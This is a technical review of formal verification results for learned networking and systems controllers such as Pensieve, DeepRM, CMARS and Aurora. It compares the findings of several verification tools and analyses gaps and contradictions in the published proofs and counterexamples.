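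An engineer could cover a continuous range by using small intervals instead of fixed values. If a chunk encoded at 750 kbps takes between 4 and 4.1 seconds to arrive, its throughput is between 732 and 750 kbps. A query that lets both inputs vary within these limits covers every real combination and a few impossible ones. But the number of interval combinations grows quickly if the eight download times can differ. diffRL leaves out the rule linking download time and throughput, so its counterexamples may contain impossible histories.

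Both teams advise designers to avoid tightly coupled inputs. For example, Pensieve could receive each past chunk's size instead of its throughput. This would provide the same information without the product, but the network would have to learn the division.

### Low quality on a fast connection

Verily's test for good conditions covers the end of a video, when one chunk is left, the buffer is quite full, and all recent chunks were at the top bitrate and arrived in less than four seconds each. Pensieve should then choose the top bitrate again, because no later chunks will need the buffer. Pensieve violated this requirement, and in 55 of the counterexamples it chose the lowest bitrate. The queries took about 40 seconds each on a laptop, about 100 minutes in total.

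Eliyahu and colleagues asked whether Pensieve could stay at the lowest bitrate for a whole short video, which would be more serious than one poor choice. They trained a version that always takes the highest-scoring bitrate and checked it with a bounded liveness query. The query covered cases where, at every step, the buffer held at least four seconds of video and past chunks had arrived in less than four seconds.

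Eliyahu and colleagues found violations for every run length k from 2 to 8. Each violation represents a video of 4(k + 1) seconds, which ranges from 12 to 36 seconds. The first chunk has the default bitrate of 750 kbps, and all the others have 300 kbps. The controller never raises the quality after what would otherwise be a reasonably cautious start.

This does not show that Pensieve would behave the same way in a long film. The number of remaining chunks is one of its inputs, so it could act differently when many are left. Some of the counterexamples may also be unrealistic. The published transition relation links the history, the last bitrate and the chunk count from one step to the next, but omits the buffer. In a real player, a chunk that arrives in less than four seconds adds more video than the viewer watches while it downloads, so the buffer grows until it is full. Unless the queries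 included this rule, the solver could have produced sequences of buffer levels that could not occur.

Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward is responsible. It heavily penalizes video freezes, which encourages low bitrates, so they suggest rewarding Pensieve more for using the available bandwidth. They also checked the properties during ten training episodes. The requirement for poor conditions, which held at the end of training, already held very early in training. This fits their explanation, but they did not test it by retraining Pensieve with a different reward.

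The freezing penalty is a less convincing explanation for Verily's counterexamples. With a nearly full buffer and fast downloads, the last chunk is unlikely to cause a freeze, and the reward also penalizes a sudden drop in quality. Pensieve's training may have included few such situations. Both teams caution that their results depend on the training data and that some of the tested systems have separate safeguards that can override the network.

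### Three different requirements for a slow connection

The table shows what each tool counted as unwanted behavior under poor conditions.

| Tool | Unwanted behavior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verily | a single choice above 300 kbps, with a buffer under 4 seconds | violations found |
| whiRL | a choice above 300 kbps at every step of a short video, with a buffer of 4 seconds | no violation found for k from 2 to 8 |
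| whiRL 2.0 | a single choice of 4,300 kbps, with a buffer of 4 seconds | proved impossible under the conditions below |

These results are compatible, because a controller that sometimes but not always picks 750 kbps on a slow connection could produce all three. In addition, Verily analyzed the network that Pensieve's designers released, whereas whiRL analyzed a newly trained one.

whiRL's result is weaker than it may sound. It does not rule out an occasional high choice, and one such choice can be enough to freeze the picture. It also says nothing about videos with more steps than the solver could handle.

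Amir and colleagues set out to replace this bounded result with a proof. They used k-induction with k = 1, which means showing that no single state is bad, and the queries took about 20 minutes. However, the appendix to their paper restricts the states much more than the description in the main text suggests:

| Input | Values in the proof |
|---|---|
| Last bitrate | the second lowest, 750 kbps |
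| Buffer level | exactly 4 seconds |
| Eight download times | apparently one shared value: 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and so on up to 15.0 seconds |
| Eight throughputs | calculated from the download time |
| Six sizes for the next chunk | fixed |
| Chunks left | any number |

Steps of 0.1 seconds give 111 download times. For each one, the only input that varies is the number of chunks left. According to a footnote in the paper, this input is the reason the number of states is infinite. The proof therefore covers 111 line segments in a 25-dimensional space. Fixing the download time also makes the throughput constant, which avoids the problem of the product.

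The conclusion is also narrow. Amir and colleagues describe it as lowering the resolution, but their formula requires only that some other bitrate score higher than 4,300 kbps. A controller that chose 2,850 kbps every time would pass. Suppose the last chunk, at 750 kbps, took 4 seconds to arrive, so the connection delivers 750 kbps. A chunk at 2,850 kbps would then take 15.2 seconds. With 4 seconds of video in the buffer, the picture would freeze for about 11 seconds.

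The proof shows that, on a steadily slow connection, this controller never jumps from 750 to 4,300 kbps at the tested speeds, however much of the video is left. It does not cover a download time of 4.05 seconds, a connection whose speed varies, a buffer below 4 seconds or a last bitrate other than 750 kbps.

The proof in whiRL 2.0 does not extend whiRL's result to longer videos, because the two results cover almost entirely different states and rule out different behavior. whiRL's runs start with one downloaded chunk and zeros in the rest of the history, so the history is not full until the eighth state. The proof in whiRL 2.0 requires a history of eight slow downloads.

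### Comparisons over most of the input space

diffRL covers far more of Pensieve's inputs because it compares pairs of decisions instead of describing one situation. Zangooei and colleagues checked three properties:

- **Capacity utilization.** Higher throughput must not lower the bitrate.
- **Rebuffering avoidance.** A fuller buffer must not lower the bitrate.
- **Robustness.** Small changes in the inputs must not change the bitrate much in either direction.

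A violation of capacity utilization is a serious fault, because the inputs could shift by at most 0.01 and only changes of three or more bitrate levels counted. For example, the controller might drop the bitrate from 4,300 to 1,200 kbps after a slight rise in measured throughput.

Each query had a 600-second limit. Marabou could not run these queries because it does not support the way the network splits its inputs into groups, so Zangooei and colleagues used Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN. When they restricted each input to the middle 60 or 80 percent of its range, the solvers settled most queries, and most of the answers for rebuffering avoidance were proofs. Over the full ranges, many more queries timed out, especially for robustness, but the solvers still produced some proofs and counterexamples.

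The restricted ranges leave out some of the most important situations. Avoiding rebuffering matters most when the buffer is almost empty, but the 60 percent setting excludes the lowest fifth of buffer levels, and the 80 percent setting excludes the lowest tenth. The last bitrate is also an input. The middle 60 percent of its range contains only 1,200, 1,850 and 2,850 kbps, so proofs at that setting do not apply to a player that has just shown a chunk at the top bitrate or at either of the two lowest. The full range includes these cases, but the solvers most often fail to reach an answer there.

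### How training changes the answer

Zangooei and colleagues saved the network every 10,000 training steps, starting with the untrained random network, and repeated the queries on each version. In the larger of their two networks, early versions violated the capacity utilization property more often, and the share of proofs grew during training. But a few violations remained in the final versions, and some queries that the solvers had proved safe became unsafe after further training.

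A proof applies only to the weights that the solver examined, so an engineer who continues training must repeat the proof. whiRL's experiment had suggested a simpler pattern, in which Pensieve learned early in training to meet the requirement for poor conditions and continued to meet it. But that experiment covered fewer training stages and a much narrower set of inputs.

Training can also make a network harder to verify. Zangooei and colleagues found that the share of undecided queries varied a lot between versions of the same network, even with the same input ranges. They suggest that later versions, though they behave more sensibly, can have more complicated boundaries between actions, which take solvers longer to analyze.

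### How much size matters

The two networks in the diffRL study have the same structure. Each of the six input groups passes through its own layer of H neurons, and another layer of H neurons combines the results. With H = 128 the network has 896 ReLUs and 103,174 parameters, and with H = 64 it has 448 ReLUs and 27,142 parameters. Halving H removes almost three quarters of the parameters because most of them connect the 6H neurons in the input groups' layers to the H neurons in the combining layer.

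Both networks earned nearly the same reward throughout training, but the solvers left about 45 percent fewer queries undecided on the smaller one. The extra neurons thus made verification harder without noticeably improving the reward. The two solvers also overlapped more on the smaller network, where about 35 percent of the answered queries could be settled by only one of them, compared with about 60 percent on the larger network.

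This is good evidence that designers should try a smaller network first, but two networks are too few to measure the effect of size precisely. Results varied enough between versions of the same network that chance differences in training could explain part of the gap.

Lin and colleagues tested three sizes of bitrate controller in NN4SysBench. They checked monotonicity and whether the controller could choose the worst bitrate under good conditions or the best one under bad conditions. The table shows Alpha-Beta-CROWN's average time over ten queries of each type.

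| Parameters | Worst or best bitrate | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| 103,000 | 5.0 to 5.1 seconds | 6.8 seconds |
| 264,000 | 6.0 to 6.3 seconds | 8.6 seconds |
| 527,000 | 6.0 to 6.1 seconds | 8.9 seconds |

A fivefold increase in parameters raised verification time by only about 20 to 30 percent. The smallest of these networks has about as many parameters as the larger network in the diffRL study, for which some queries were still undecided after ten minutes. The two sets of queries differ in several ways; for example, NN4SysBench's monotonicity queries concern the score of one output instead of the bitrate the controller chooses. Still, the contrast suggests that the property being checked and the range of inputs can affect verification time more than the number of parameters does.

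NN4SysBench provides little evidence about whether Pensieve itself is safe. Lin and colleagues retrained and simplified the networks so that solvers could run them, and they warn that a violation in their version may not exist in the original. Many of their requirements are also desirable rather than essential. Bitrate control was already part of the NN4Sys test set in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

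### Requirements based on older algorithms

In all of these studies, people chose the requirements for Pensieve. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) presents SpecTRA, which instead generates requirements from conventional algorithms for the same task. For Pensieve, it uses one algorithm that chooses the bitrate based on the buffer level and another, called MPC, that plans several chunks ahead using predicted throughput. SpecTRA could use more than two algorithms, but its developers expect that this would leave fewer interesting regions of behavior and could make the requirements worse.

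This could save experts from choosing every threshold by hand. But it uses the older algorithms as a standard, and Mao and colleagues built Pensieve to outperform such algorithms. When Pensieve violates one of these requirements, an engineer still has to decide whether its choice was a mistake or an improvement.

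## Results for cluster scheduling and radio resource allocation

Requirements seem easier to write for a job scheduler than for a video player. For example, a scheduler should not try to start a job when the cluster is full, and it should presumably start a waiting job when the cluster is idle. Verily and whiRL both checked DeepRM against four requirements of this kind, and each found violations of three. A later proof with whiRL 2.0 showed that a single behavior of the network caused two of whiRL's three violations.

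### Four requirements for DeepRM

DeepRM takes the resources in use, the queued jobs and the size of the backlog as input, and either starts one of those jobs or waits. The test cluster has 10 units each of processor capacity and memory, and the queue in whiRL's version of DeepRM has five places.

Even so, the input image is large. The dimensions Eliyahu and colleagues give work out to 2 × 6 × 10 × 20 = 2,400 values for the cluster and the queue, plus some for the backlog.

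The requirements involve two kinds of job. A small job needs one unit of each resource for one time step, and a large job needs the entire cluster for 20 steps.

| Cluster | Queue | Required decision | Verily | whiRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half in use | five small jobs | start one | violated | holds |
| empty | one large job | start it | holds | violated |
| full | five small jobs | wait | violated | violated |
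| full | five large jobs | wait | violated | violated |

Both tools took only seconds per requirement. Kazak and colleagues expected this, because each query fixes most of the inputs and leaves the solver little to search.

Verily and whiRL give conflicting results about which requirement holds, and the whiRL paper is itself inconsistent. Eliyahu and colleagues list the half-used cluster with five small jobs as the case they proved, but then describe the proof as covering an empty cluster with one large job, the requirement Verily had proved two years earlier.

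The error is probably in the description, not the list. With whiRL 2.0, Amir and colleagues later proved that the network never waits when five small jobs fill the queue. If they analyzed the same network, as their description of the setup suggests, that requirement cannot be among whiRL's three violations, so the large-job requirement must be. Amir and colleagues restate whiRL's proved requirement with an empty cluster instead of a half-used one, and they omit the large-job requirement. Their proof covers both versions of the small-job requirement.

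The disagreement with Verily may still reflect a real difference in behavior, because the tools examined different networks. Kazak and colleagues used the network released by DeepRM's designers. Eliyahu and colleagues trained their own variant, which chooses actions deterministically instead of sampling them from a probability distribution.

### One habit behind several answers

Amir and colleagues used input abstraction to let processor and memory usage take any value. They then proved, within seconds, that the network scores "start job 2" higher than "wait" whenever five identical jobs, whether small or large, fill the queue.

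"Wait" can therefore never have the highest score in these situations, which explains three of whiRL's four answers:

- When half the cluster is free and five small jobs are waiting, the network always tries to start one, as it should.
- When the cluster is full and five small jobs are waiting, it still tries to start one.
- When the cluster is full and five large jobs are waiting, it does the same.

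Amir and colleagues proved the opposite of each of these two requirements for the full cluster, which confirmed that the network makes the wrong choice in every state the requirements cover. whiRL's counterexamples alone could not have shown whether such errors were rare. The proof also makes the good result less reassuring, because the network that starts a small job when there is room would also start it if there were none.

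Amir and colleagues conclude that the network is biased towards job 2, but their formula establishes something weaker, since another job could score higher than job 2. Because the five jobs are identical, it hardly matters which one the network picks, and the important result is that it never waits.

The rule is also specific to one trained network. In Verily's counterexample for the half-used cluster, the released network does wait with five small jobs in the queue. The rule does not explain the violation with a single large job either, because the other four places in the queue are empty.

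### How serious the violations are

How much harm DeepRM does by never waiting depends on what happens when it tries to start a job that does not fit. In the simulator that Mao and colleagues built for DeepRM, such an attempt advances the clock by one step, just as waiting does. Training therefore gave the network no reason to prefer waiting when the cluster was full, which probably explains why it never waits. On a real cluster whose software ignored impossible requests, never waiting would be harmless.

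The single large job is harder to judge. DeepRM learned to hold back large jobs, and this one would occupy the whole cluster for 20 steps, so waiting might be sensible. But if no other job arrives and the inputs stay the same, a deterministic network will produce the same decision at every step, and the job will never start. Kazak and colleagues name job starvation as a typical liveness violation for a scheduler, but none of the three tools checked DeepRM for it.

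Kazak and colleagues also used Verily to find a flaw in DeepRM's input. An occupied cell in the image can have many different values, which the designers intended for display, so infinitely many inputs describe the same half-used cluster. Certain choices of these values can trigger bad decisions even when all other inputs stay the same. The network has learned to depend on values that should not affect which job it starts. Giving every occupied cell the same value could avoid this.

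### A scheduler whose network grows with the workload

Decima, the scheduler for data-processing jobs, is harder to verify than one would expect of a network with only 48 neurons. Each job is a graph of connected stages, and Decima is a graph neural network, which repeats the same small calculations at every node. The calculation a solver has to analyze therefore grows with the number and size of the jobs.

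*Scalable Verification of GNN-based Job Schedulers* (2022) presents vegas, a verifier for job schedulers that use graph neural networks. One property it checks is strategy-proofness, meaning that users cannot gain an advantage by misdescribing their jobs. The test cases start with 5 or 10 jobs of about nine nodes each, so the larger ones have about 90 nodes. With a one-hour limit, 10-job queries took about 3.5 to 5.5 minutes on average, depending on the configuration.

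The developers deliberately chose difficult cases, in which Decima gave its two highest-ranked jobs similar scores, and tested whether the second-ranked job could benefit from being misdescribed. This is a good way to stress a verifier, but the results cannot show how often misdescribing a job would help it under an ordinary workload.

### Radio capacity for network slices

A mobile operator can divide its network into slices, each serving users with similar needs under its own service agreement. Zangooei and colleagues' own controller, CMARS, sets how many blocks of radio capacity one slice gets. The goal is to use as few blocks as possible without breaking the agreements. Its 19 inputs describe how often the slice has recently missed its targets, the signal quality, the capacity available and the demand from other slices.

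In the diffRL study, Zangooei and colleagues checked three symbolic properties:

- **Contention-aware allocation.** Higher demand from other slices must not increase this slice's allocation.
- **Channel compensation.** A weaker signal must not reduce the allocation, because each block then carries less data.
- **Robustness.** Small changes in the inputs must not change the allocation much in either direction.

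The four tested networks had two or three layers of 32 neurons and either 15 or 30 possible allocations. Inputs ranged from 0 to 1 and could shift by at most 0.01. The queries covered only jumps of at least 8 blocks for networks with 15 allocations, or 16 blocks for those with 30. Even with this generous tolerance, the solvers found at least one violation of every property in every network.

The most striking violation occurs in the two-layer network with 30 allocations, where a shift of 0.001 in the inputs changes the allocation from 3 blocks to 29. This happens when there is little traffic, few active devices and no recent failures to meet the agreement. Giving 29 blocks to a nearly idle slice defeats the purpose of CMARS, although it may do little immediate harm if the other slices are quiet too. Measurement noise could also make the allocation swing between the two values.

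Such a jump is possible because the network scores each allocation as a separate option. Its structure doesn't force 3 blocks and 4 blocks to have similar scores, so the region of inputs where 3 blocks scores highest can border the region where 29 does. The size of the input shift in a counterexample therefore indicates little about how fragile the network is. Zangooei and colleagues (2023) found a change of 16 blocks after a shift of only 0.0001 in a CMARS network with a single layer of 32 neurons. That smaller network did satisfy channel compensation with no tolerance.

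A second counterexample could do more damage. In the two-layer network with 15 allocations, a small shift cuts the allocation from 9 blocks to 1 when the queues are about half full, many devices are active, and the slice has already been missing its targets. The score for 9 blocks falls sharply, from 0.705 to −0.018, so the switch is not just the result of a near-tie. However, the change is exactly eight blocks, which the property's written definition allows and only the stricter queries forbid.

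### Three solvers on the same queries

CMARS is small and simple enough for all three kinds of solver, so they can be compared directly on it. The time limit per query was the same as for Pensieve. The table sums Zangooei and colleagues' counts for the three properties. Each cell shows how many queries the solver proved safe, found a violation for, and left undecided.

| Network | Queries | Marabou | Gurobi | Alpha-Beta-CROWN |
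|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 15 allocations | 112 | 23 / 27 / 62 | 84 / 28 / 0 | 68 / 19 / 25 |
| 2 layers, 30 allocations | 420 | 238 / 3 / 168 | 416 / 4 / 0 | 416 / 4 / 0 |
| 3 layers, 15 allocations | 112 | 0 / 80 / 32 | 0 / 50 / 62 | 0 / 31 / 81 |
| 3 layers, 30 allocations | 420 | 337 / 6 / 77 | 377 / 6 / 37 | 372 / 4 / 44 |

The published counts for Marabou on the two-layer network with 30 allocations add up to 409 instead of 420. Zangooei and colleagues also write that Alpha-Beta-CROWN finished every query on the three-layer network with 30 allocations, but their counts appear to show this for the two-layer network.

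Gurobi, the mixed-integer optimizer, settled every query on both two-layer networks but left more than half undecided on the three-layer network with 15 allocations. On that larger network, Marabou found 80 violations, Gurobi found 50, and Alpha-Beta-CROWN, despite its competition record, found only 31.

This reversal probably reflects the difference between proving a requirement and refuting it. No solver proved any query safe on that network, and at least 80 of the 112 forbidden jumps are possible. Tight bounds help little when a requirement is false, because the solver still has to find a specific input that violates it. On the other three-layer network, where most jumps are impossible, Gurobi and Alpha-Beta-CROWN both proved more queries safe than Marabou did.

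Network size alone does not predict which solver will do best. The Aurora network in the same study has layers four times as wide as those of CMARS, but only nine inputs. Over Aurora's full input ranges, only Gurobi reached any answer within the time limit.

The comparison also depends on the setup. Gurobi ran with 28 threads, after Zangooei and colleagues tightened the range of each neuron to reduce the number of yes-or-no variables. Marabou ran in a mode that splits queries and solves the parts in parallel. For Alpha-Beta-CROWN, they found that splitting the input ranges worked better than splitting the neurons, and they extended the tool to use the conditions on the output at the same time. Alpha-Beta-CROWN gets much of its speed from graphics processors, but they list an Intel server processor as their hardware and mention no graphics processor, so a different machine could change the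 ranking.

Running several solvers still makes sense, since none did best on all four networks. An engineer who only wants to know whether a network passes can stop at the first real violation. Running the remaining queries shows which other jumps are possible.

This extra information is useful for the two-layer network with 30 allocations. Only 2 of its 210 robustness queries have a solution, presumably the jump between 3 and 29 blocks in each direction, so the designers could concentrate on that border. Zangooei and colleagues describe both networks with 30 allocations as mostly reliable based on such counts. But the counts measure how many kinds of large jump can happen, not how often they would happen in use. A single kind of jump could occur every day if the network often operated near that border.

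The extra layer did not make CMARS safer. With 15 allocations, the two-layer network allows 28 of the 112 forbidden jumps and the three-layer network allows at least 80. With 30 allocations, both networks allow only a few. Zangooei and colleagues conclude that depth does not necessarily improve compliance. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion, because they tested one trained network of each design and another training run might have given different results.

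### Datacenters and autoscalers

Engineers who regularly retrain a controller often have to decide whether to replace the current version. Chakravarthy, Narodytska and colleagues addressed this problem in *Property-Driven Evaluation of RL-Controllers in Self-Driving Datacenters* (2022), for a VMware project that adjusts settings such as cache size. They sampled states from the training data and used a verifier to try to certify that the controller's action would stay the same when the relevant inputs shifted by up to 5 percent. The robustness score is the share of sampled states that pass. A similar monotonicity score uses sequences of states in which chosen measurements rise steadily.

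Chakravarthy and colleagues first compared four controllers trained about a week apart under similar workloads. The controllers' rewards were almost identical, from 131.5 to 132.1, and the robustness scores ranged only from 98.0 to 99.0 percent. The monotonicity scores differed more, from 86.1 to 94.1 percent, and the controller with the highest monotonicity score also remained the most robust under larger shifts. In a second test with five controllers, the two with the highest rewards became unstable under larger shifts, so the team preferred one with a slightly lower reward.

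A robustness score of 99 percent means that bad jumps are rare around the sampled states, but a severe one could still exist elsewhere. diffRL's queries can find such a jump anywhere in the input range, but they do not show whether the controller will ever come near it. An operator would want both the scores and the query results. VMware's data came from a simulator, so even the sampled states may differ from those in a customer's datacenter.

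No verification of a learned autoscaler or datacenter controller appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Zangooei and colleagues suggest FIRM as a candidate for verification. It adjusts the processor time, memory, cache, disk and network bandwidth of microservices. One natural requirement is that it should not allocate more resources when utilization falls. They expect its neural network to be small enough for existing solvers, but they did not test this.

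The annual competition does not cover schedulers or resource allocators either, so tool developers have no competition results to improve on in these areas. According to Ladner and colleagues, the computer-systems problems in 2026 covered database indexes, size estimates for database query results, and video bitrates.

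## Results for Internet congestion control

The most ambitious proofs about a learned network controller are two that cover infinitely long runs of Aurora, a congestion controller. One of them contradicts a counterexample that largely the same team published in the same year.

### Custard and the risk of standing still

Kazak and colleagues did the earliest check, on Aurora's predecessor, Custard. They searched for an unchanging history that would leave Custard stuck at one rate forever. The search allowed any latency up to 100 milliseconds and practically any sending rate.

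Verily found no such history, even when the rates of sending and acknowledgement could differ slightly. Each query took about a minute. The result rules out only a rate that never changes. Custard could still alternate between two low rates or slow down on an idle link, so Kazak and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the system is correct. As with Aurora, the team had to replace Custard's tanh functions with ReLUs and retrain it, so the result applies to the retrained version, which earned similar rewards.

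### Aurora's inputs and output

Jay and colleagues divide time into short intervals and keep the sending rate constant within each one. From the acknowledgements, the sender computes three numbers per interval:

- **Latency gradient.** This is the rate at which latency is changing. A value of 0.01 means that latency is rising by 10 milliseconds per second.
- **Latency ratio.** This is the average latency in the interval divided by the lowest average in any interval of the connection so far. A value near 1 suggests that packets are hardly queuing.
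- **Sending ratio.** This is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. It is 1 if every packet arrives and 2 if half of them are lost.

Jay and colleagues avoided absolute values, such as latency in milliseconds, so that a policy trained on one kind of link would work on others. In training, a history of two intervals eventually did about as well as the usual ten, but a single interval did not.

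Aurora's output raises or lowers its sending rate, but the rate is not one of its inputs. Aurora can therefore return to the same state, as defined for verification, while sending much more slowly than before.

### whiRL's four requirements

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties, all for histories in which latency stays close to its minimum, with every latency gradient between −0.01 and 0.01 and every latency ratio between 1 and 1.01. The first two properties assume no packet loss. The other two assume that at least half of the packets are lost in every interval, which can happen with low latency if the link's buffer is too small to hold a queue.

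| Property | Sending ratios | Aurora must | Type | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all 1 | eventually change its rate | liveness | no violation for k up to 10 | seconds |
| 2 | all 1 | eventually speed up | liveness | violation at k = 2 | seconds |
| 3 | all at least 2 | slow down immediately | safety | violation at k = 1 | seconds |
| 4 | all at least 2 | eventually slow down | liveness | no violation for k up to 8 | up to hours; no answer within 24 hours for k = 9 and 10 |

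The violation of property 2 is the most worrying. Although conditions are excellent, Aurora keeps lowering its rate until it reaches the minimum, and then stays there. If the output were −1 each time, the rate would halve about every 28 decisions. Slowing down keeps an uncongested link uncongested, so nothing in the environment would cause Aurora to raise its rate again.

This counterexample could in principle be spurious, because whiRL's model of the environment is permissive and allows some impossible behavior, such as latency that keeps rising by 10 milliseconds per second while staying within 1 percent of its minimum. The results for properties 1 and 2 together make that unlikely. At k = 2, the published formula requires a loop of one repeated state, so all ten intervals in the history have the same measurements. Property 1 then means that the output is never exactly zero for such a history.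 The output of a neural network like this one varies continuously with its inputs, so it cannot change sign without passing through zero. It therefore has the same sign for every constant history in the range, and the counterexample to property 2 shows that this sign is negative.

If whiRL's queries match the published formulas, this version of Aurora lowers its sending rate in every steady state with excellent network conditions, including the realistic one in which latency stays at its minimum and every packet arrives. Eliyahu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

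The violation of property 3 is milder. Aurora outputs exactly zero, which keeps its rate unchanged despite high and fluctuating losses. A solver stops at the first input that satisfies the query, so this example does not show whether Aurora would ever increase its rate under such losses.

Properties 3 and 4 describe the same conditions, but property 4 allows Aurora to delay as long as it eventually slows down, so Aurora could fail property 3 and still satisfy property 4. However, Yang and colleagues later used Reinfier to overturn the finding that Aurora satisfies property 4, after they found a mistake in whiRL's encoding.

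Limited training may explain the failure under heavy loss. According to *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Aurora started each training run at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's bandwidth. Sending at 1.5 times the bandwidth into a full buffer gives a sending ratio of 1.5, or about 1.6 with the highest random loss used in training. Aurora would have encountered ten consecutive intervals with a ratio of 2 or more only if it had sped up much more. The same explanation does not work for property 2, because low latency without loss is common on a lightly used link.

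More training did not help either. Eliyahu and colleagues checked the network after each of seven training episodes. Properties 1 and 4 held from the first episode onward, and properties 2 and 3 never did. The researchers suspect that the reward penalizes certain bad outcomes so heavily that the network learns to avoid those and little else.

This is plausible for Pensieve but less so for Aurora, because an agent that slows down on an idle link loses far more reward from reduced throughput than it avoids in penalties. With 1,500-byte packets, a full 6-megabit link carries 500 packets per second, which earns 5,000 points under Jay and colleagues' reward. The penalty for loss is at most 2,000 points, and half a second of latency subtracts 500.

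### A proof that conflicts with a counterexample

Amir and colleagues used k-induction in whiRL 2.0 to prove two liveness properties of Aurora. Proving that Aurora eventually raises its rate under excellent conditions took a few seconds with k = 2. Proving that it eventually lowers its rate under heavy loss with low latency took about four and a half hours with k = 5. The second proof covers runs of any length, so it would also settle the cases k = 9 and k = 10 of property 4, where whiRL timed out.

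The first proof and whiRL's counterexample to property 2 cannot both be correct for the same network and conditions. The counterexample is a loop in which conditions are excellent and Aurora never speeds up. One pass through the loop gives two consecutive states of this kind, which is what the k-induction query searches for at k = 2, so the solver should have returned SAT. A larger k would not change this, because a run can repeat the loop any number of times.

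Amir and colleagues write that they proved the property as whiRL had formulated it, and they do not mention the contradiction. They do refer to an earlier violation under excellent conditions, but describe it as a violation of a safety property, that Aurora should never slow down in a single step. Eliyahu and colleagues had reported it for the liveness property. The published details differ in a few places:

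| | whiRL | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Latency gradients | −0.01 to 0.01 | −ε to ε |
| Latency ratios | 1 to 1.01 | 1 to 1 + ε |
| Sending ratios | 1 | 1 |
| Required output | positive | positive |
| Neural network | 48 ReLUs | 48 ReLUs in one hidden layer |
| Result at k = 2 | loop without speeding up | no two such states in a row |

Amir and colleagues give no value for ε in this proof. If ε was much smaller than 0.01, whiRL's counterexample might fall outside the range. But whiRL's first two results imply that its network slows down in every steady excellent state. If so, the violation would remain even with ε = 0, and a smaller ε could not explain the conflict unless the network was also different.

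The network may well be a different one. Jay and colleagues' design has two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 neurons, while Amir and colleagues describe a single layer of 48, the same total. Even networks of the same design can behave differently if they are trained separately.

The proof may instead have been about property 1. Amir and colleagues' conference slides list all four of whiRL's properties, with k = 2 next to "eventual increase" and k = 1 next to the requirement to slow down immediately. These are the values at which whiRL found violations, which would make sense if both violations still stood and the new proof established only that the rate eventually changes. However, the appendix to the whiRL 2.0 paper clearly requires a positive output.

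Neither paper explains the conflict or gives enough detail to resolve it. *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021) makes the code and original experiments public, and Eliyahu and colleagues released theirs too, so someone could run each team's query on the other's network. Until someone does, the proof is weak evidence that Aurora speeds up on an idle link.

The other proof has a similar problem because Yang and colleagues found a violation of the corresponding whiRL property. If whiRL 2.0 inherited the encoding mistake, it proved something different from what Amir and colleagues intended. Both results could be correct if whiRL 2.0 analyzed a different network.

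### What the invariants revealed

Amir and colleagues also applied their search for tipping points to two requirements that Aurora fails. The search for a limit on rate cuts under excellent conditions finishes within seconds, but they do not report the limit. Such a limit restricts only a single decision. For example, if the output never fell below −2, no decision could divide the rate by more than 1.05, but a long series of cuts could still bring the rate down to the minimum.

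The other search, for the sending ratio above which Aurora always slows down, stops once it has located that threshold to within 1. This is coarse at low ratios, because going from 1 to 2 raises packet loss from zero to 50 percent. It matters less at higher ratios, where going from 4 to 5 raises loss only from 75 to 80 percent.

The results became more interesting when Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data, until each earned about the same reward as the original. The copies failed in different ways:

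- In some copies, failures depended on how much the losses varied. The copy could fail to slow down only if the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest. It would always slow down at a steady 75 percent loss, but might not if losses swung between 50 and 75 percent.
- In other copies, the absolute level mattered. The copy always slowed down if every sending ratio was between 1 and some value M, but not if the ratios could go slightly above M.

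The second pattern seems to have another fault that Amir and colleagues do not discuss. The range from 1 to M includes histories in which every ratio is 1, meaning no packets are lost. If the pattern is taken literally, such a copy also slows down whenever conditions are excellent, which is the behavior that whiRL found and the k = 2 proof supposedly rules out.

Simulations confirm that controllers with equal rewards can perform very differently. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* describes tests of 16 copies of Aurora that earned high rewards in the training environment, selected from more than 100 trained copies. The researchers tested them on links with small buffers, where the initial sending rate could be up to eight times the bandwidth. At that rate, about seven of every eight packets are lost. Only seven of the 16 copies coped well. The researchers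 used a verifier to identify the other nine, as the next section describes.

A proof or counterexample for one trained copy of a controller is weak evidence about another, even if both have the same design, training data and reward. This applies to all the results for Aurora, because each team replaced the original tanh network with a retrained one.

### Comparing decisions on similar inputs

Zangooei and colleagues analyzed yet another version, which uses a history of three intervals and has hidden layers of 128 neurons. They took the retrained network from an earlier project by other researchers. With diffRL, they checked three symbolic properties:

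- If the share of acknowledged packets rises, Aurora must not switch from speeding up to slowing down.
- If the latency ratio falls, Aurora must not switch from speeding up to slowing down.
- If any of the inputs change slightly, Aurora must not switch in either direction.

Inputs could shift by at most 0.01, and a switch counted only if the output was at least 0.25 from zero both before and after the shift. Each query again had a ten-minute limit.

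| Range of each input | Marabou | Gurobi | Alpha-Beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle 70 percent | all three hold | all three hold | all three hold |
| full range | no answer | all three violated | no answer |

The three properties overlap, so the results in the table contain less information than they appear to. The robustness property allows every shift that the other two allow, and it forbids the same switch. Proving robustness over the middle 70 percent therefore also proves the other two. Over the full range, a violation of either of the other two is also a violation of robustness.

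Restricting nine inputs to the middle 70 percent of their ranges leaves only about 4 percent of the input space by volume. It also excludes the conditions that a congestion controller should ideally maintain. The latency ratio is never less than 1, so values near 1 fall in the lowest 15 percent of its range, which the 70 percent setting removes. The share of acknowledged packets is also at the edge of its range when no packets are lost. The proofs therefore cover none of the low-latency situations that whiRL examined.

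Any violation that Gurobi found must have at least one input in these outer parts of the ranges. It could involve an extreme combination of measurements that no real link would produce, or an ordinary connection with short queues and little loss. Zangooei and colleagues describe specific counterexamples for CMARS but not for Aurora, so it is hard to judge how serious the Aurora violations are. In each one, the output changes by at least 0.5 when no input changes by more than 0.01, so the neural network is very sensitive to small changes in at least some parts of its input space.

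Since a controller that always slows down passes all three comparisons, they would not detect the fault that whiRL found under excellent conditions.

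## Using the verifier to train, select and override controllers

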